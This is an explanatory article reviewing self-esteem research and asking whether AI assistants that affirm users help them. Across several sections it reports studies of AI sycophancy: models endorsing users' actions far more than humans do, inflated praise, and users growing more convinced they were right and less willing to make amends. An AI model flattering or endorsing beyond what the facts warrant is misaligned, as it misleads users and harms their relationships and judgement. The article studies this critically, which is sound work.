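# Does affirming users help them? What research on raising self-esteem implies for AI assistants

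## Self-esteem, affirmation and the question of benefit

Self-esteem is a person's own evaluation of their worth, which psychologists usually measure with a short questionnaire. It is one of the most studied topics in psychology, and Orth and Robins (2022), in *Is High Self-Esteem Beneficial?*, counted over 26,000 articles on it since 2003. Much of that work bears on whether people do better at school, get on better with others or feel happier after parents, teachers or therapists raise their self-esteem. Optimism was high around 1990, when a Californian task force suggested self-esteem as a remedy for problems from crime to school failure. Researchers still disagree on whether high self-esteem causes good outcomes, mostly results from them, or helps only some people under some conditions.

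Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people ask for facts, feedback and personal advice, now face the same question. Affirmation here means any reply that approves of a user's person, actions, beliefs or feelings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees, flatters or endorses more than the facts warrant. One defence of an assistant that affirms freely is that people benefit from feeling good about themselves. Research on self-esteem can test that defence, though less directly than one might hope.

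### What the questionnaires measure

The standard measure of self-esteem is the *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, which the sociologist Morris Rosenberg (1965) developed with a sample of 5,024 pupils in the last two years of high school in New York State. People mark how strongly they agree with ten statements, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" and "I certainly feel useless at times". Each answer earns 0 to 3 points, with the scoring reversed for the five negative statements, so totals run from 0 to 30. The scale includes no check of the answers against the person's conduct or abilities, so a careless surgeon can score as high as a careful one.

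Rosenberg's scale asks about feelings in general, so it mostly measures trait self-esteem, the lasting level, which is stable. *Self-Esteem and Self-Compassion* (Muris and Otgaar, 2023) describes a study that followed people from adolescence to old age, in which a person's standing relative to others stayed predictable across decades. State self-esteem, the level at a given moment, changes constantly, and researchers word their questions differently to measure it. The questionnaires in *Schadenfreude and the spread of political misfortune* measure the trait with one statement, "I have high self-esteem", and the state with a separate set that people answer according to how they feel "right now".

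*Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem* shows how momentary (state) self-esteem relates to lasting (trait) self-esteem. Participants received approval or disapproval from others over many rounds and kept rating their self-worth. Those with low trait self-esteem gave lower ratings throughout (0.62 on average, against 0.80), and their ratings also varied more. In the model fitted to the data, ratings changed when the feedback was better or worse than the person had expected. If that holds outside the laboratory, praise that someone has come to expect will do little even for their state self-esteem. A rise in state self-esteem five minutes after a compliment does not show a rise in trait self-esteem, and nearly all the claims about school, work and health are about the trait.

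Self-esteem can also be global, meaning a person's overall evaluation of themselves, or domain-specific, meaning their evaluation of themselves in one area, such as schoolwork, friendships or looks. The difference matters when interpreting a claim like "self-esteem improves grades", because a pupil's opinion of their own mathematics partly reflects how well they have been doing in it.

Self-esteem is most often confused with narcissism, a sense of superiority and entitlement. Questionnaires suggest that the two are different, though psychologists have often treated narcissism as excessive self-esteem. Hyatt, Sleep and colleagues (2018), in *Narcissism and self-esteem*, point out that Rosenberg's items ask about adequacy, such as being a person of worth on a level with others or doing things "as well as most other people". Everyone in a group can agree with these items. A widely used narcissism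 questionnaire instead includes statements that place the respondent above others, such as "If I ruled the world, it would be a much better place". In their data on 4,711 people, narcissism was associated with callousness and entitlement, while self-esteem was associated with less depression and anxiety and had little relationship with aggression and similar conduct.

Narcissism and self-esteem are distinct traits. Orth and Robins put the correlation between them at about .30 to .40, which, when squared, means they share 9 to 16 per cent of their variation. The correlation would be far higher if narcissism were just very high self-esteem, and, as *Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self-esteem in children* argues, nobody could then combine high narcissism with low self-esteem. A programme that makes people think more of themselves might therefore raise either one, and a score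 on one is a poor guide to the other.

### Two numbers that recur in the evidence

Experiments mostly report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose a group that researchers praised averages 22 on the Rosenberg scale and an unpraised group averages 20. If the standard deviation is 5 points, d is 0.4, and the typical praised person scores above roughly 66 per cent of the unpraised group. CEBMa's *Effect Sizes* lists the statistician Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen warned that these labels are relative. *Benchmarks*, an online guide, cites an older statistics text's remark that an effect of 2.0 might be poor and one of 0.1 good, depending on costs and benefits.

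Nobody can randomly assign teenagers to ten years of high self-esteem. For long-term questions, researchers follow people over time and estimate a prospective effect: how far one measure predicts a later outcome after they take the earlier level of that outcome into account. With self-esteem and school grades, both in standard deviations, the calculation is

$$\text{grades}_2 = s \cdot \text{grades}_1 + b \cdot \text{self-esteem}_1 + \text{error}$$

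where 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later measurements, s is the stability of grades, and b is the prospective effect. Take invented but plausible figures. Self-esteem correlates .30 with grades now and .29 with grades two years on, and s is .70. Most of that .29 is old news. Pupils with high self-esteem already had better grades, and good grades persist, which accounts for .30 × .70 = .21. The remaining .08 is b. It means that if two pupils start with equal grades and one has self-esteem a full standard deviation higher, the prediction for that pupil's later grades is .08 standard deviations higher.

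Prospective effects are much smaller than ordinary correlations because they are estimated after controlling for earlier grades, so Cohen's labels don't fit them. *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* (Orth, Meier and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,028 such effects from the standard model and proposed .03 as small, .07 as medium and .12 as large, based on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A "large" effect on this scale is large relative to published psychology, which doesn't mean it is large in somebody's life. Orth and Robins, two of the paper's seven authors, both argue that self-esteem is beneficial. The percentiles don't depend on that view, but the choice to call .12 "large" somewhat strengthens their argument.

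A prospective effect also doesn't prove that one thing causes the other. A calm home might raise a child's self-esteem this year and their grades next year, even if neither affects the other. Orth and Robins call such findings necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

### Five replies to one message

For an assistant, "affirmation" covers several different acts. Suppose someone writes: "My friend was an hour late again. She obviously doesn't respect me, so I shouted at her in front of everyone. Was that fair?"

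| Kind of reply | What an assistant might write | What the reply approves of |
|---|---|---|
| Person praise | "You're an honest and caring friend." | Who the user is |
| Endorsement | "Yes, you were right to shout. She had it coming." | What the user did |
| Agreement with a belief | "Someone who keeps you waiting like that doesn't respect you." | The user's reading of the friend |
| Validation of feelings | "An hour is a long time to sit there. Of course you were angry." | The anger, as understandable, with no verdict on the shouting |
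| Useful criticism | "The lateness is a real problem. But shouting in front of people probably humiliated her, and you could apologise for that and still ask her to be on time." | The complaint, but not the way the user made it |

A single reply can mix different kinds of affirmation. It can validate the user's feelings and also offer useful criticism, as a good friend probably would. The kinds can also conflict. In an earlier version of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that answers "No, you did not do anything wrong" disagrees with the user's belief but endorses their action. A test that counts only agreement would score that reply as independent-minded.

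*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully") and of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It judges whether praise is excessive by what the work merits and what one could expect of the person. In one of its examples, a model congratulates a five-year-old on a simple sum, which seems right. In another, the same model tells an engineer "Great work!" for an equally easy sum. The second is inflated praise, meaning praise that goes beyond what the work or conduct merits.

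These distinctions also appear in how models behave. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) generated replies to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and had two other models rate about 8,900 of the replies on nine behaviours. The behaviours fell into three clusters: soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the events) and endorsing the user's account. How much a reply soothed was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed (correlation .04). When the researchers instructed the model to act as a close friend, it soothed and endorsed more than by default and reframed less. When told to act as a licensed therapist, it also soothed more, but it endorsed less and reframed more. Reassurance about the user's worth fell in the same cluster as validation of feelings, so a trial of a "warm" chatbot may well be testing those two together.

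Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found a similar split inside models. They recorded a model's internal activity with and without a given behaviour, then added the average difference back while the model was answering. Doing this for agreement made the model agree with more false claims but barely changed how often it gave praise, and the same intervention for praise had little effect on agreement. The tests mostly used sums and simple facts, which are very different from quarrels between friends. Still, developers should not assume that training a model to stop agreeing with errors also removes its flattery.

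The kinds may affect people differently, though none of this shows that they do, and the research is scattered across them. A classroom experiment on "you're so clever" tests person praise, while the trials in which people discuss a quarrel with an AI system test endorsement. A large psychological literature covers the self-affirmation exercise, in which people reflect on their own values or strengths, usually in writing, and nobody praises them. Despite its name, the exercise resembles none of the five replies, so if it helps people, that is only weak evidence that a complimentary assistant would.

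Preference training partly determines which kind of reply a user gets. Developers ask people which of several replies they prefer, often train a second model to imitate those judgments, and then adjust the assistant toward the replies that score higher. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such data a proxy, because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a reply. The proxy can miss things. In the study by Chi and colleagues, ordinary raters spotted only 60 per cent of the endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful.

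### From kind words to a better life

The case for affirming users on grounds of self-esteem needs three claims to hold together:

1. The words raise the user's self-esteem.
2. Higher self-esteem makes a person's life go better.
3. An assistant's words work like the words that psychologists have studied.

Most of the enthusiasm for self-esteem rests on the claim that it improves lives. Evidence for that claim is easy to mistake for evidence that affirmation helps people, but it doesn't show that words can raise self-esteem. Even if they can, the self-esteem they raise must also be the kind that improves lives. A brief lift in mood or a gain in narcissism would not qualify. Orth and Robins, who think the benefits are real, warn that self-esteem boosted by an intervention may not bring the benefits of self-esteem that arose on its own.

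If months of encouragement from an assistant raised trait self-esteem by 0.2 standard deviations, and self-esteem had an entirely causal prospective effect of .10 on some outcome, the outcome would improve by 0.02 standard deviations, because the two effects multiply. That gain might still be worth having across millions of users and many years, but an equally small harm caused in some other way would cancel it.

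The claim that an assistant's words work like a person's is the least studied of the three. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which praise from computers affected people's feelings and trust even when they recognised it as insincere. That is some reason to expect an effect, though feelings and trust are not self-esteem. The sociometer account, which Muris and Otgaar summarise, gives a reason for doubt. It holds that self-esteem tracks how much other people value their relationship with us. On this account, a coach's praise raises a player's self-esteem because the coach knows the player and might have said something else. An assistant that approves of nearly everyone supplies little such information, and it is unclear whether people experience its approval as being valued by anybody. If this account is right, raising a lonely person's self-esteem also does not by itself give them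 more friends.

Affirmation can also help or harm without changing self-esteem. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a conflict with an AI system that endorsed their position came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make repairs. A changed opinion about the conflict is enough to explain this, without any rise in self-esteem. But someone who feels understood may calm down enough to hear the criticism that follows, and a student who learns which paragraph of an essay worked can write the next essay better without thinking more highly of themselves.

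## The case that high self-esteem causes good outcomes

Orth and Robins make the best-documented case that higher self-esteem improves people's lives. An influential 2003 review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues had found few benefits apart from happiness. Since then, researchers have published many longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, often in large or nationally representative samples. Orth and Robins reviewed these studies for relationships, school, work, mental health, physical health and antisocial behaviour. People with higher self-esteem tended to do better later in all six. The effects were small, averaging about .10, but they held for men and women and across ages and ethnic groups.

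Orth and Robins put much weight on the range of outcomes that self-esteem predicts, which includes school grades, depression and convictions for violent crime. They find it hard to think of a non-causal explanation for all of these, such as self-esteem being only a by-product of success.

### How self-esteem could improve a life

People who hold this view think persistence is probably an important part of the explanation. Suppose two students fail their first statistics test. The one with high self-esteem can treat it as one bad result and study for the retake, while the other takes it as proof that she is stupid and stops going to lectures. Self-handicapping makes this worse. Some people with low self-esteem put off work or withdraw from it because feedback on a real effort would hurt. Starting an essay the night before lowers a student's mark, but she can protect her opinion of herself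 by blaming the mark on the late start.

Some of the other mechanisms are social. People who accept themselves tend to show it, others see them as more competent and attractive, and friendships form more easily. People with low self-esteem hold back to protect themselves from rejection. *Work Experiences and Self-Esteem Development* (Krauss and Orth, 2022) applies the same idea to work, where someone who opens up to colleagues is likely to get more help from them. People with high self-esteem may also apply for jobs with more responsibility. One longitudinal study found that rumination, or dwelling on one's troubles, accounted for part of the effect of low self-esteem on depression.

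There is much less evidence for these mechanisms than for the outcomes, and Orth and Robins ask for more research on them. If high self-esteem helps because people persist after bad news, they need to hear the bad news to benefit, and an AI assistant that calls a failing essay excellent withholds it.

### The effects they collected

The main figures come from four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Orth co-wrote three: the one on work, one on relationships (Harris and Orth, 2020), and one on depression and anxiety (Sowislo and Orth, 2013). Valentine, DuBois and Cooper (2004) wrote the fourth, on school. Each figure in the table is a prospective effect.

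| Later outcome | Effect of self-esteem | 95% confidence interval | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of relationships | .08 | .06 to .10 | 35 | 21,995 |
| School achievement | .08 | .07 to .09 | 60 | 49,266 |
| Job satisfaction | .09 | .07 to .11 | 15 | 14,374 |
| Job success | .08 | .01 to .16 | 6 | 3,360 |
| Job resources, such as support and autonomy | .10 | .05 to .15 | 6 | 2,782 |
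| Income | .05 (not significant) | just below 0 to .10 | 7 | 7,534 |
| Job stressors, such as time pressure | −.09 (not significant) | −.19 to .01 | 4 | 1,770 |
| Depression | −.16 | −.18 to −.14 | 77 | 35,501 |
| Anxiety | −.10 | −.14 to −.06 | 18 | 3,597 |

The review's main text gives −.08 for the effect of self-esteem on later anxiety, but Sowislo and Orth report that figure for the effect of anxiety on later self-esteem. Compared with typical prospective effects, where .07 is medium and .12 is large, most of these effects are medium and the one on depression is large.

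School achievement is the only outcome in the table for which every study used an objective measure (grades or standardised test scores). That makes its figure the most trustworthy, although the meta-analysis also covered pupils' beliefs about their academic ability, which predicted achievement better than global self-esteem did.

Studies mostly measure job satisfaction, depression and anxiety through people's own reports. Someone who rates herself generously may also rate her job generously, which would inflate the link between self-esteem and job satisfaction. Orth and Robins reply that the same generosity also raised her earlier job rating, so controlling for that rating removes much of the problem. For relationships, the effect was smaller when someone else described the relationship. In a separate meta-analysis by Cameron and Granger (2018), which used only outside reports and observed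 behaviour, self-esteem correlated .15 with relationship quality and .11 with social acceptance, but only .02 with whether relationships lasted. These are mostly plain correlations from a single point in time, so they are not comparable with the figures in the table.

Some individual studies had better measures than the meta-analyses. Von Soest and colleagues (2016) used national records and found that self-esteem in adolescence predicted education, income and employment at age 31, after controlling for gender, parents' social position and school grades. In a New Zealand birth cohort, Trzesniewski and colleagues (2006) found that adolescents with low self-esteem were more likely to be convicted of a violent crime by age 26. There is less evidence on physical health, and no meta-analysis of prospective effects. One 12-year study found that self-esteem had an effect of .11 on people's ratings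 of their own health but only −.05 on a count of ten health problems such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

Nearly all of this research comes from Western countries. In the work meta-analysis, 29 of the 30 samples did, and the other was Japanese.

### How a study tries to separate cause from result

Pupils with high self-esteem get better grades, but good grades also raise self-esteem. To separate the two effects, researchers measure both in the same pupils, and again a year or more later. Later grades can't have caused earlier self-esteem, but earlier grades could have, so researchers compare pupils who started with equal grades and check whether those with higher self-esteem got better grades later. This difference is called a prospective effect. They also test the reverse, checking whether pupils who started with equal self-esteem but better grades gained more self-esteem. Many studies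 also control for third variables, such as family income or intelligence, that might affect both.

Meta-analysts seldom have every pupil's data, but they can calculate the effect from three correlations. Krauss and Orth obtained most of their figures this way:

$$b = \frac{r_{S_1Y_2} - r_{Y_1Y_2} \cdot r_{S_1Y_1}}{1 - r_{S_1Y_1}^2}$$

S is self-esteem, Y is the outcome, and 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later measurements. The numerator is the correlation between earlier self-esteem and the later outcome, minus the part that the earlier outcome can account for. The denominator adjusts for the correlation between self-esteem and the outcome at the first measurement.

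The effect of .08 is in standard deviations, so if exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, it equals .08 × 15 = 1.2 points. If two pupils both score 60 this year and one has self-esteem a standard deviation higher than the other, that pupil is predicted to score 1.2 points higher on the next exam. Even if the whole effect were causal, a programme that raised self-esteem by 0.2 standard deviations would add about a quarter of a point.

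### Why small effects might still matter

Orth and Robins first defend this effect, which seems small at a quarter of a point, by arguing that other supposed causes have no larger effects under the same kind of analysis. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can manage a task, has an effect of .07 on academic performance, and insecure attachment has an effect of .05 on substance use.

They also compare self-esteem with drugs that doctors recommend. Taking drugs such as ibuprofen correlates .14 with pain relief, and taking aspirin correlates .02 with avoiding death from a heart attack. The comparison is weaker than it looks because randomised trials established what those drugs do, whereas nobody knows how much of the .10 for self-esteem is causal. Aspirin is also worth taking for a tiny effect because it costs almost nothing and can prevent death. The comparison does support the narrower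 point that a causal effect of .10 would be worth having if it took little money or effort to produce.

Their better argument is that small effects add up. If the pupil's self-esteem stays one standard deviation higher for years, and 70 per cent of any advantage carries over from one exam to the next, the gap grows from 1.2 points at the first exam to 2.0 at the second and 2.6 at the third, and levels off at 1.2 / (1 − .70) = 4 points. The same pupil may also be a little less depressed and get on slightly better with friends. All of this requires a lasting difference in self-esteem, so a compliment that wears off by the evening would not produce it.

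Self-esteem and good outcomes can also cause each other. Harris and Orth found that self-esteem had an effect of .08 on relationships, and that relationships had an equal effect on self-esteem. At work, the effects of self-esteem ranged from .05 to .10, and the effects on self-esteem ranged from .02 to .05. Self-esteem had an effect of −.16 on depression, and depression had an effect of −.08 on self-esteem. Success can raise self-esteem while self-esteem also contributes to success, though critics sometimes take evidence for the first effect as evidence against the second. Friends may raise a person's self-esteem, which then makes it easier to find more friends. If there is such a loop, helping someone with a job application or a friendship can also start it.

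### Keeping narcissism out of the estimate

Orth and Robins argue that researchers should measure narcissism separately from self-esteem, because it can hide the benefits of self-esteem. In six longitudinal studies that measured both, low self-esteem still predicted depression after the researchers controlled for narcissism, while the effect of narcissism fell to roughly zero once they controlled for self-esteem. In other longitudinal research, people with high self-esteem later had fewer serious illnesses, accidents and job losses, while narcissistic people had more. Narcissism also damages relationships once others get to know the person.

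The evidence on aggression and other antisocial behaviour is weaker because, when Orth and Robins wrote, no longitudinal study of these behaviours had examined self-esteem and narcissism together. In studies that measure people at a single point in time, high self-esteem is associated with less antisocial behaviour and narcissism with more, and both links get stronger when researchers control for the other trait. No study had yet separated the two traits when looking at school, work or physical health. Orth and Robins expect the same pattern there, which is reasonable but untested.

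### What these designs cannot rule out

Longitudinal studies can only control for variables that researchers measured. In the meta-analyses on school and relationships, controlling for likely third variables made little difference, which is evidence for a causal effect. But when Boden, Fergusson and Horwood (2008) controlled for 23 variables, the effects of adolescent self-esteem on adult life became weak or disappeared.

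Orth and Robins object that some of those variables, such as depression and shyness, may be mediators, meaning steps through which low self-esteem does harm. If low self-esteem makes a girl depressed and depression makes her drop out of school, controlling for depression removes the effect researchers are trying to measure. The objection is fair, but depression may also come first and lower both her self-esteem and her grades, in which case researchers have to control for it. Sowislo and Orth's figures suggest that low self-esteem leads to depression and that depression also lowers self-esteem.

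#### Stable differences between people

Even when researchers control for earlier grades, self-esteem can predict later grades without affecting them. Suppose a stable home raises both self-esteem and grades, but self-esteem has no effect on grades. Two pupils score 60 this year. The one with high self-esteem probably comes from a stable home and usually scores more than 60, so she probably had a bad day. The one with low self-esteem probably had a good day. Next year both move back towards their usual scores, and the pupil with high self-esteem scores higher.

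The formula can't detect this. If self-esteem correlates .30 with grades in both years, and grades correlate .70 from one year to the next, it gives (.30 − .70 × .30) / (1 − .30²) = .10. Orth and Robins report the same average effect. An effect of that size can therefore appear even if self-esteem doesn't influence grades, though theirs may not have arisen this way. Their argument from breadth is also weaker, because a stable home or a calm temperament could plausibly improve grades, mood and conduct. Controlling for family income accounts only for differences between homes that track income.

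Lucas (2023) used simulated data to make this criticism of the traditional method in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. Under realistic assumptions, the method was very likely to find effects that did not exist, and it sometimes underestimated real ones.

A newer method, the random-intercept model, compares each person with their own long-run average. It tests whether people whose self-esteem is below their average later become more depressed than usual. Genes and childhood don't change from year to year, so if their influence is constant, they can't explain why one year was worse than another.

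Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021) applied both methods to ten samples totaling 12,766 people in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*. With the traditional method, the effect of self-esteem on depression was −.13, close to the −.16 in the table. With the newer method, it was −.03 and not statistically significant. Robins was also an author of that paper, but he and Orth do not discuss the result in their 2022 review.

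Orth and colleagues defend the traditional method because it measures something different. It compares people with low self-esteem to people with high self-esteem, whereas the newer method looks at ups and downs around a person's own level. In their example, if a mother is equally warm every year, the newer method can't show an effect of her warmth, even if it raised her child's self-esteem. The newer method was also less precise. Its estimates ranged from −.09 to .10 across the ten samples, compared with −.19 to −.10 for the traditional one. A preprint, *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, also opposes making the newer method the default.

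They are right that the newer method can miss lasting effects. But −.13 still isn't a good estimate, because it mixes any effect of self-esteem with other differences between the two groups. An assistant can't change a user's temperament or childhood. At best it can raise the user's self-esteem above its usual level, so the relevant evidence is about change within a person. For a brief rise, −.03 is the more relevant figure, and for a lasting one neither method gives a reliable answer. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, argues that researchers should stop debating only models, say how long they expect an effect to take, and consider other study designs.

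#### Newer longitudinal and genetic studies

Other studies of change within a person have found larger effects. *Reciprocal relationships between self-esteem, coping styles and anxiety symptoms among adolescents* (2023) found that when adolescents' self-esteem was lower than usual for them, they later had more anxiety, with effects of −.10 and −.11 over two intervals. The effects of anxiety on later self-esteem were slightly larger, at about −.13. An earlier study of depression by Masselink and colleagues (2018) also found effects of −.11 or stronger. The −.03 estimate is therefore not conclusive, though it comes from far more samples.

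For relationships, the evidence favours the opposite causal direction. *Self-esteem and satisfaction with social relationships across time* (de Moor, Denissen, Orth and colleagues, 2021) analysed ten years of annual data on 14,741 people. It found that changes in people's satisfaction with their relationships affected their self-esteem more than the reverse. In a summary for general readers, de Moor writes that raising one's self-esteem is "not a miracle fix" for relationships.

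Even a good within-person study can lead researchers to mistake a correlation for a cause. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain that comparing people with themselves controls for what stays constant but not for what changes. In their example, a party makes people talkative at once and happy for several days, so talkativeness seems to cause the later happiness. Similarly, a new job might raise someone's self-esteem in March and relieve their depression by June, making it seem that higher self-esteem relieved the depression.

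Twin studies can show whether genes contribute to the link between self-esteem and mental health. Genetic differences account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in self-esteem, according to estimates cited in *Maternal parenting and the development of adolescent self‐esteem* (2026). If the same genes also protect people from depression, self-esteem would predict depression even if it didn't cause it. *Association of Self-esteem with Mental Health and Personality* (2026) found that both genes and experiences that twins do not share contributed to the link. The genetic contribution is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't prove one, because genes that raise self-esteem would also reduce depression if higher self-esteem reduced it. The contribution from unshared experiences is consistent with a causal effect in either direction.

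### Support for interventions, with conditions

Orth and Robins think it is worth developing programmes that raise self-esteem, and they cite earlier programmes that seem to have improved school performance and reduced depression and anxiety. But they don't want to repeat the self-esteem movement of the 1970s. They write that schools should wait until researchers know how to raise self-esteem lastingly, which programmes work, and for whom. A programme should serve people who have low self-esteem or are at risk of it, and it should raise their self-esteem, not their narcissism. This is difficult because people with low self-esteem sometimes react badly to affirmations meant to help them, and because a programme that works in a study may fail when a whole population gets it.

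They are hopeful about apps, which cost less than school programmes and may appeal more to young people. Their evidence is a trial in which an app changed other personality traits, which doesn't show that an app can raise self-esteem. An assistant that praises every user alike would meet few of their conditions. It would not target people with low self-esteem or check for narcissism, and it would reach a whole population before anyone had tested whether the praise raises self-esteem permanently.

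## The case that self-esteem is mostly a result of doing well

Pupils with good marks tend to have higher self-esteem, perhaps only because good marks make them think better of themselves. If so, raising their self-esteem directly won't improve their marks. Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues came to roughly this conclusion about school in *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* (2003). They were responding to a movement that expected self-esteem to bring much greater benefits, and they found little evidence that it helps in most other areas of life.

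### California's task force

In 1986 John Vasconcellos, a member of California's State Assembly, persuaded the governor to fund a task force on self-esteem at $245,000 a year. In the Los Angeles Times article *Self-Esteem Task Force Gets Down to Grass Roots*, he described it as an effort "to find a vaccine" for six major social ills. The hope was to spend less public money on crime, drug and alcohol abuse, teenage pregnancy and welfare dependency, and Vasconcellos also expected better results at school. Baumeister and colleagues recount that he hoped to help balance the state's budget too, because people with high self-esteem earn more and so pay more tax. But if people gain self-esteem because they earn more, raising their self-esteem would bring in no extra tax.

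The task force's 25 members never agreed on what self-esteem was, according to the Online Archive of California's *Task Force to Promote Self-Esteem and Personal and Social Responsibility Records, 1986-1990*. They asked a team of scholars to review the evidence, which led to the book *The Social Importance of Self-Esteem* (Mecca, Smelser and Vasconcellos, 1989). Its foreword presents the project as a way to promote wellbeing instead of only reacting to social problems. But Neil Smelser, one of the editors, admitted that every chapter found disappointingly weak associations between self-esteem and its supposed consequences. He still wrote "We all know this to be true" of the claim that low self-esteem was a powerful cause of social problems.

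The task force published its final report in 1990. Education Week (1991) reported that 50 of California's 58 counties had set up similar groups within a year. Vasconcellos was still confident in *Self-Esteem Movement Gains Mainstream Respect* (Los Angeles Times, 1996), where he said they had asked whether self-esteem was important and "the answer was clearly yes".

### How the 2003 review chose its evidence

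The American Psychological Society, an organisation of research psychologists, later appointed its own task force on self-esteem. Its members, Roy Baumeister, Jennifer Campbell, Joachim Krueger and Kathleen Vohs, had to find out whether high self-esteem causes good outcomes. They write that their views changed as they worked.

Their search found 15,059 publications with "self esteem" in the abstract. They left out unpublished dissertations, studies of what causes self-esteem, and most books and chapters without original data. They focused on outcomes that matter to society, such as marks, health and crime. Wherever possible they wanted objective evidence or reports from other people, and they favoured experiments and studies that followed people over time. In *Exploding the Self-Esteem Myth*, an article for general readers, Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues say that about 200 relevant studies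 remained. They attribute the cut to the demand for objective measures, though the other criteria must have removed many publications too.

They then described the studies one by one without pooling the results, which makes small effects easy to miss. A study needs about 1,200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .08, so a reviewer who reads smaller studies separately will find mostly null results even if the effect is real. The objection is weaker for school and smoking, where several of the studies were much larger than that.

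### Why self-reports exaggerate the benefits

People get a high self-esteem score by describing themselves favourably. If researchers then ask them how attractive, popular or clever they are, some will describe themselves favourably again. The two scores will correlate even if self-esteem has no connection with actual looks, popularity or intelligence.

Suppose each score consists of something real plus a general tendency to rate oneself generously, g. If the real parts are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between self-esteem (S) and the self-rated outcome (Y) is

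$$r_{SY} = \frac{\text{variance of } g}{\text{SD of } S \times \text{SD of } Y}$$

where SD is the standard deviation. If generosity accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in both scores, they correlate .30, and all of it comes from the way people fill in questionnaires.

In 1995, Ed Diener and colleagues used photographs to compare people's self-esteem with their looks. Self-esteem correlated .59 with people's ratings of their own looks. When judges rated full-length photographs of the same people, the correlation was .06, and when the judges saw only faces, without flattering clothes or jewellery, it was zero. In another study, self-esteem correlated .35 with people's ratings of their own intelligence but −.07 with their scores on an IQ test.

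Social skills showed a similar gap. Duane Buhrmester and colleagues asked students and their roommates to rate the students on five skills. Students with high self-esteem rated themselves higher on all five, with correlations from .20 for managing conflict to .63 for starting relationships. The roommates' ratings correlated significantly with self-esteem only for starting relationships, at .38. For the other four skills, the correlations ran from .01 to .15.

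People who underrate themselves also contribute to the distortion. In one experiment, strangers talked for ten minutes and then guessed how much their partner liked them. Partners liked people with high and low self-esteem equally, but those with low self-esteem guessed too low, while those with high self-esteem guessed quite accurately. Some people with low self-esteem seem to rate most things harshly, including their own lives, which can make low self-esteem look more damaging than it is.

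Baumeister and colleagues think this bias helps explain why teachers and therapists believed in raising self-esteem. A pupil who thinks better of himself may sincerely report that his work has improved, and his teacher may agree, even though his test scores haven't changed. Users of an AI assistant could likewise say that months of encouragement have made them better writers or partners when they haven't improved. Checking would require reading their writing or asking their partners.

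### Which comes first, marks or self-esteem?

The review examined school performance most thoroughly. Across 128 studies with more than 200,000 participants, self-esteem and academic performance had an average correlation of .21 to .26. This could be because self-esteem raises marks, because good marks raise self-esteem, or because something else, such as family background, raises both.

Jerald Bachman and Patrick O'Malley tried to separate these explanations with data from Youth in Transition, a national study that followed more than 1,600 young men from 1966, when they were in 10th grade and about 15, until 1974. They had expected self-esteem to matter, because confident pupils might aim higher and persist longer. In their 1977 analysis, self-esteem at school correlated with how far the young men later went in education, but family background, ability and early school performance accounted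 for nearly all of that correlation. The direct effect of self-esteem was .072 on final education and .061 on occupational status, and neither was significant. However, success at work seemed to raise self-esteem.

The best-known result from these data is sometimes credited to Bachman and O'Malley, but the review attributes it to Morris Rosenberg, Carmi Schooler and Carrie Schoenbach (1989). They analysed nearly 1,900 boys from the same study. Marks and self-esteem correlated .24 in 10th grade and .25 in 12th, but these correlations don't show which one causes the other. Using both years, they estimated that the effect of marks on self-esteem was .15 and the effect of self-esteem on marks was .08. Only the effect of marks on self-esteem was statistically significant. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that self-esteem was the result of good marks, not their cause.

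That conclusion is too strong. A nonsignificant estimate of .08 means that the effect could be zero, but it could also be .08 or more. A plain correlation of .08 among 1,900 boys would be clearly significant, so the model's estimate must be much less precise than the sample size suggests. Orth and Robins cite a pooled effect of the same size as evidence that self-esteem helps school achievement, so the two sides' disagreement about school is partly about how to interpret the same number.

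Sheila Pottebaum and colleagues (1986) tested more than 23,000 pupils in the same two grades and found that self-esteem and achievement predicted each other almost equally. Self-esteem in 10th grade correlated .11 with achievement in 12th, and achievement in 10th grade correlated .12 with self-esteem in 12th. Pottebaum's team thought a shared cause was more likely than mutual influence, because it seemed implausible that two things would affect each other equally. This reason is weak, because Harris and Orth later found equal effects in both directions between self-esteem and relationships. But a shared cause would produce the same pattern, and researchers who followed more than 700 children from age 4 to 15 in a separate study concluded that ability and social class explained the link.

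The clearest support for the view that success comes first is from Norway, where Einar Skaalvik and Knut Hagtvet followed 600 children for a year and a half and used teachers' ratings of their work. Children who did well came to think of themselves as good at schoolwork, and this raised their overall self-esteem. High overall self-esteem did not lead to better work, and in the older group it predicted slightly worse work a year later. However, some analyses suggested that children who thought they were good at schoolwork went on to do better.

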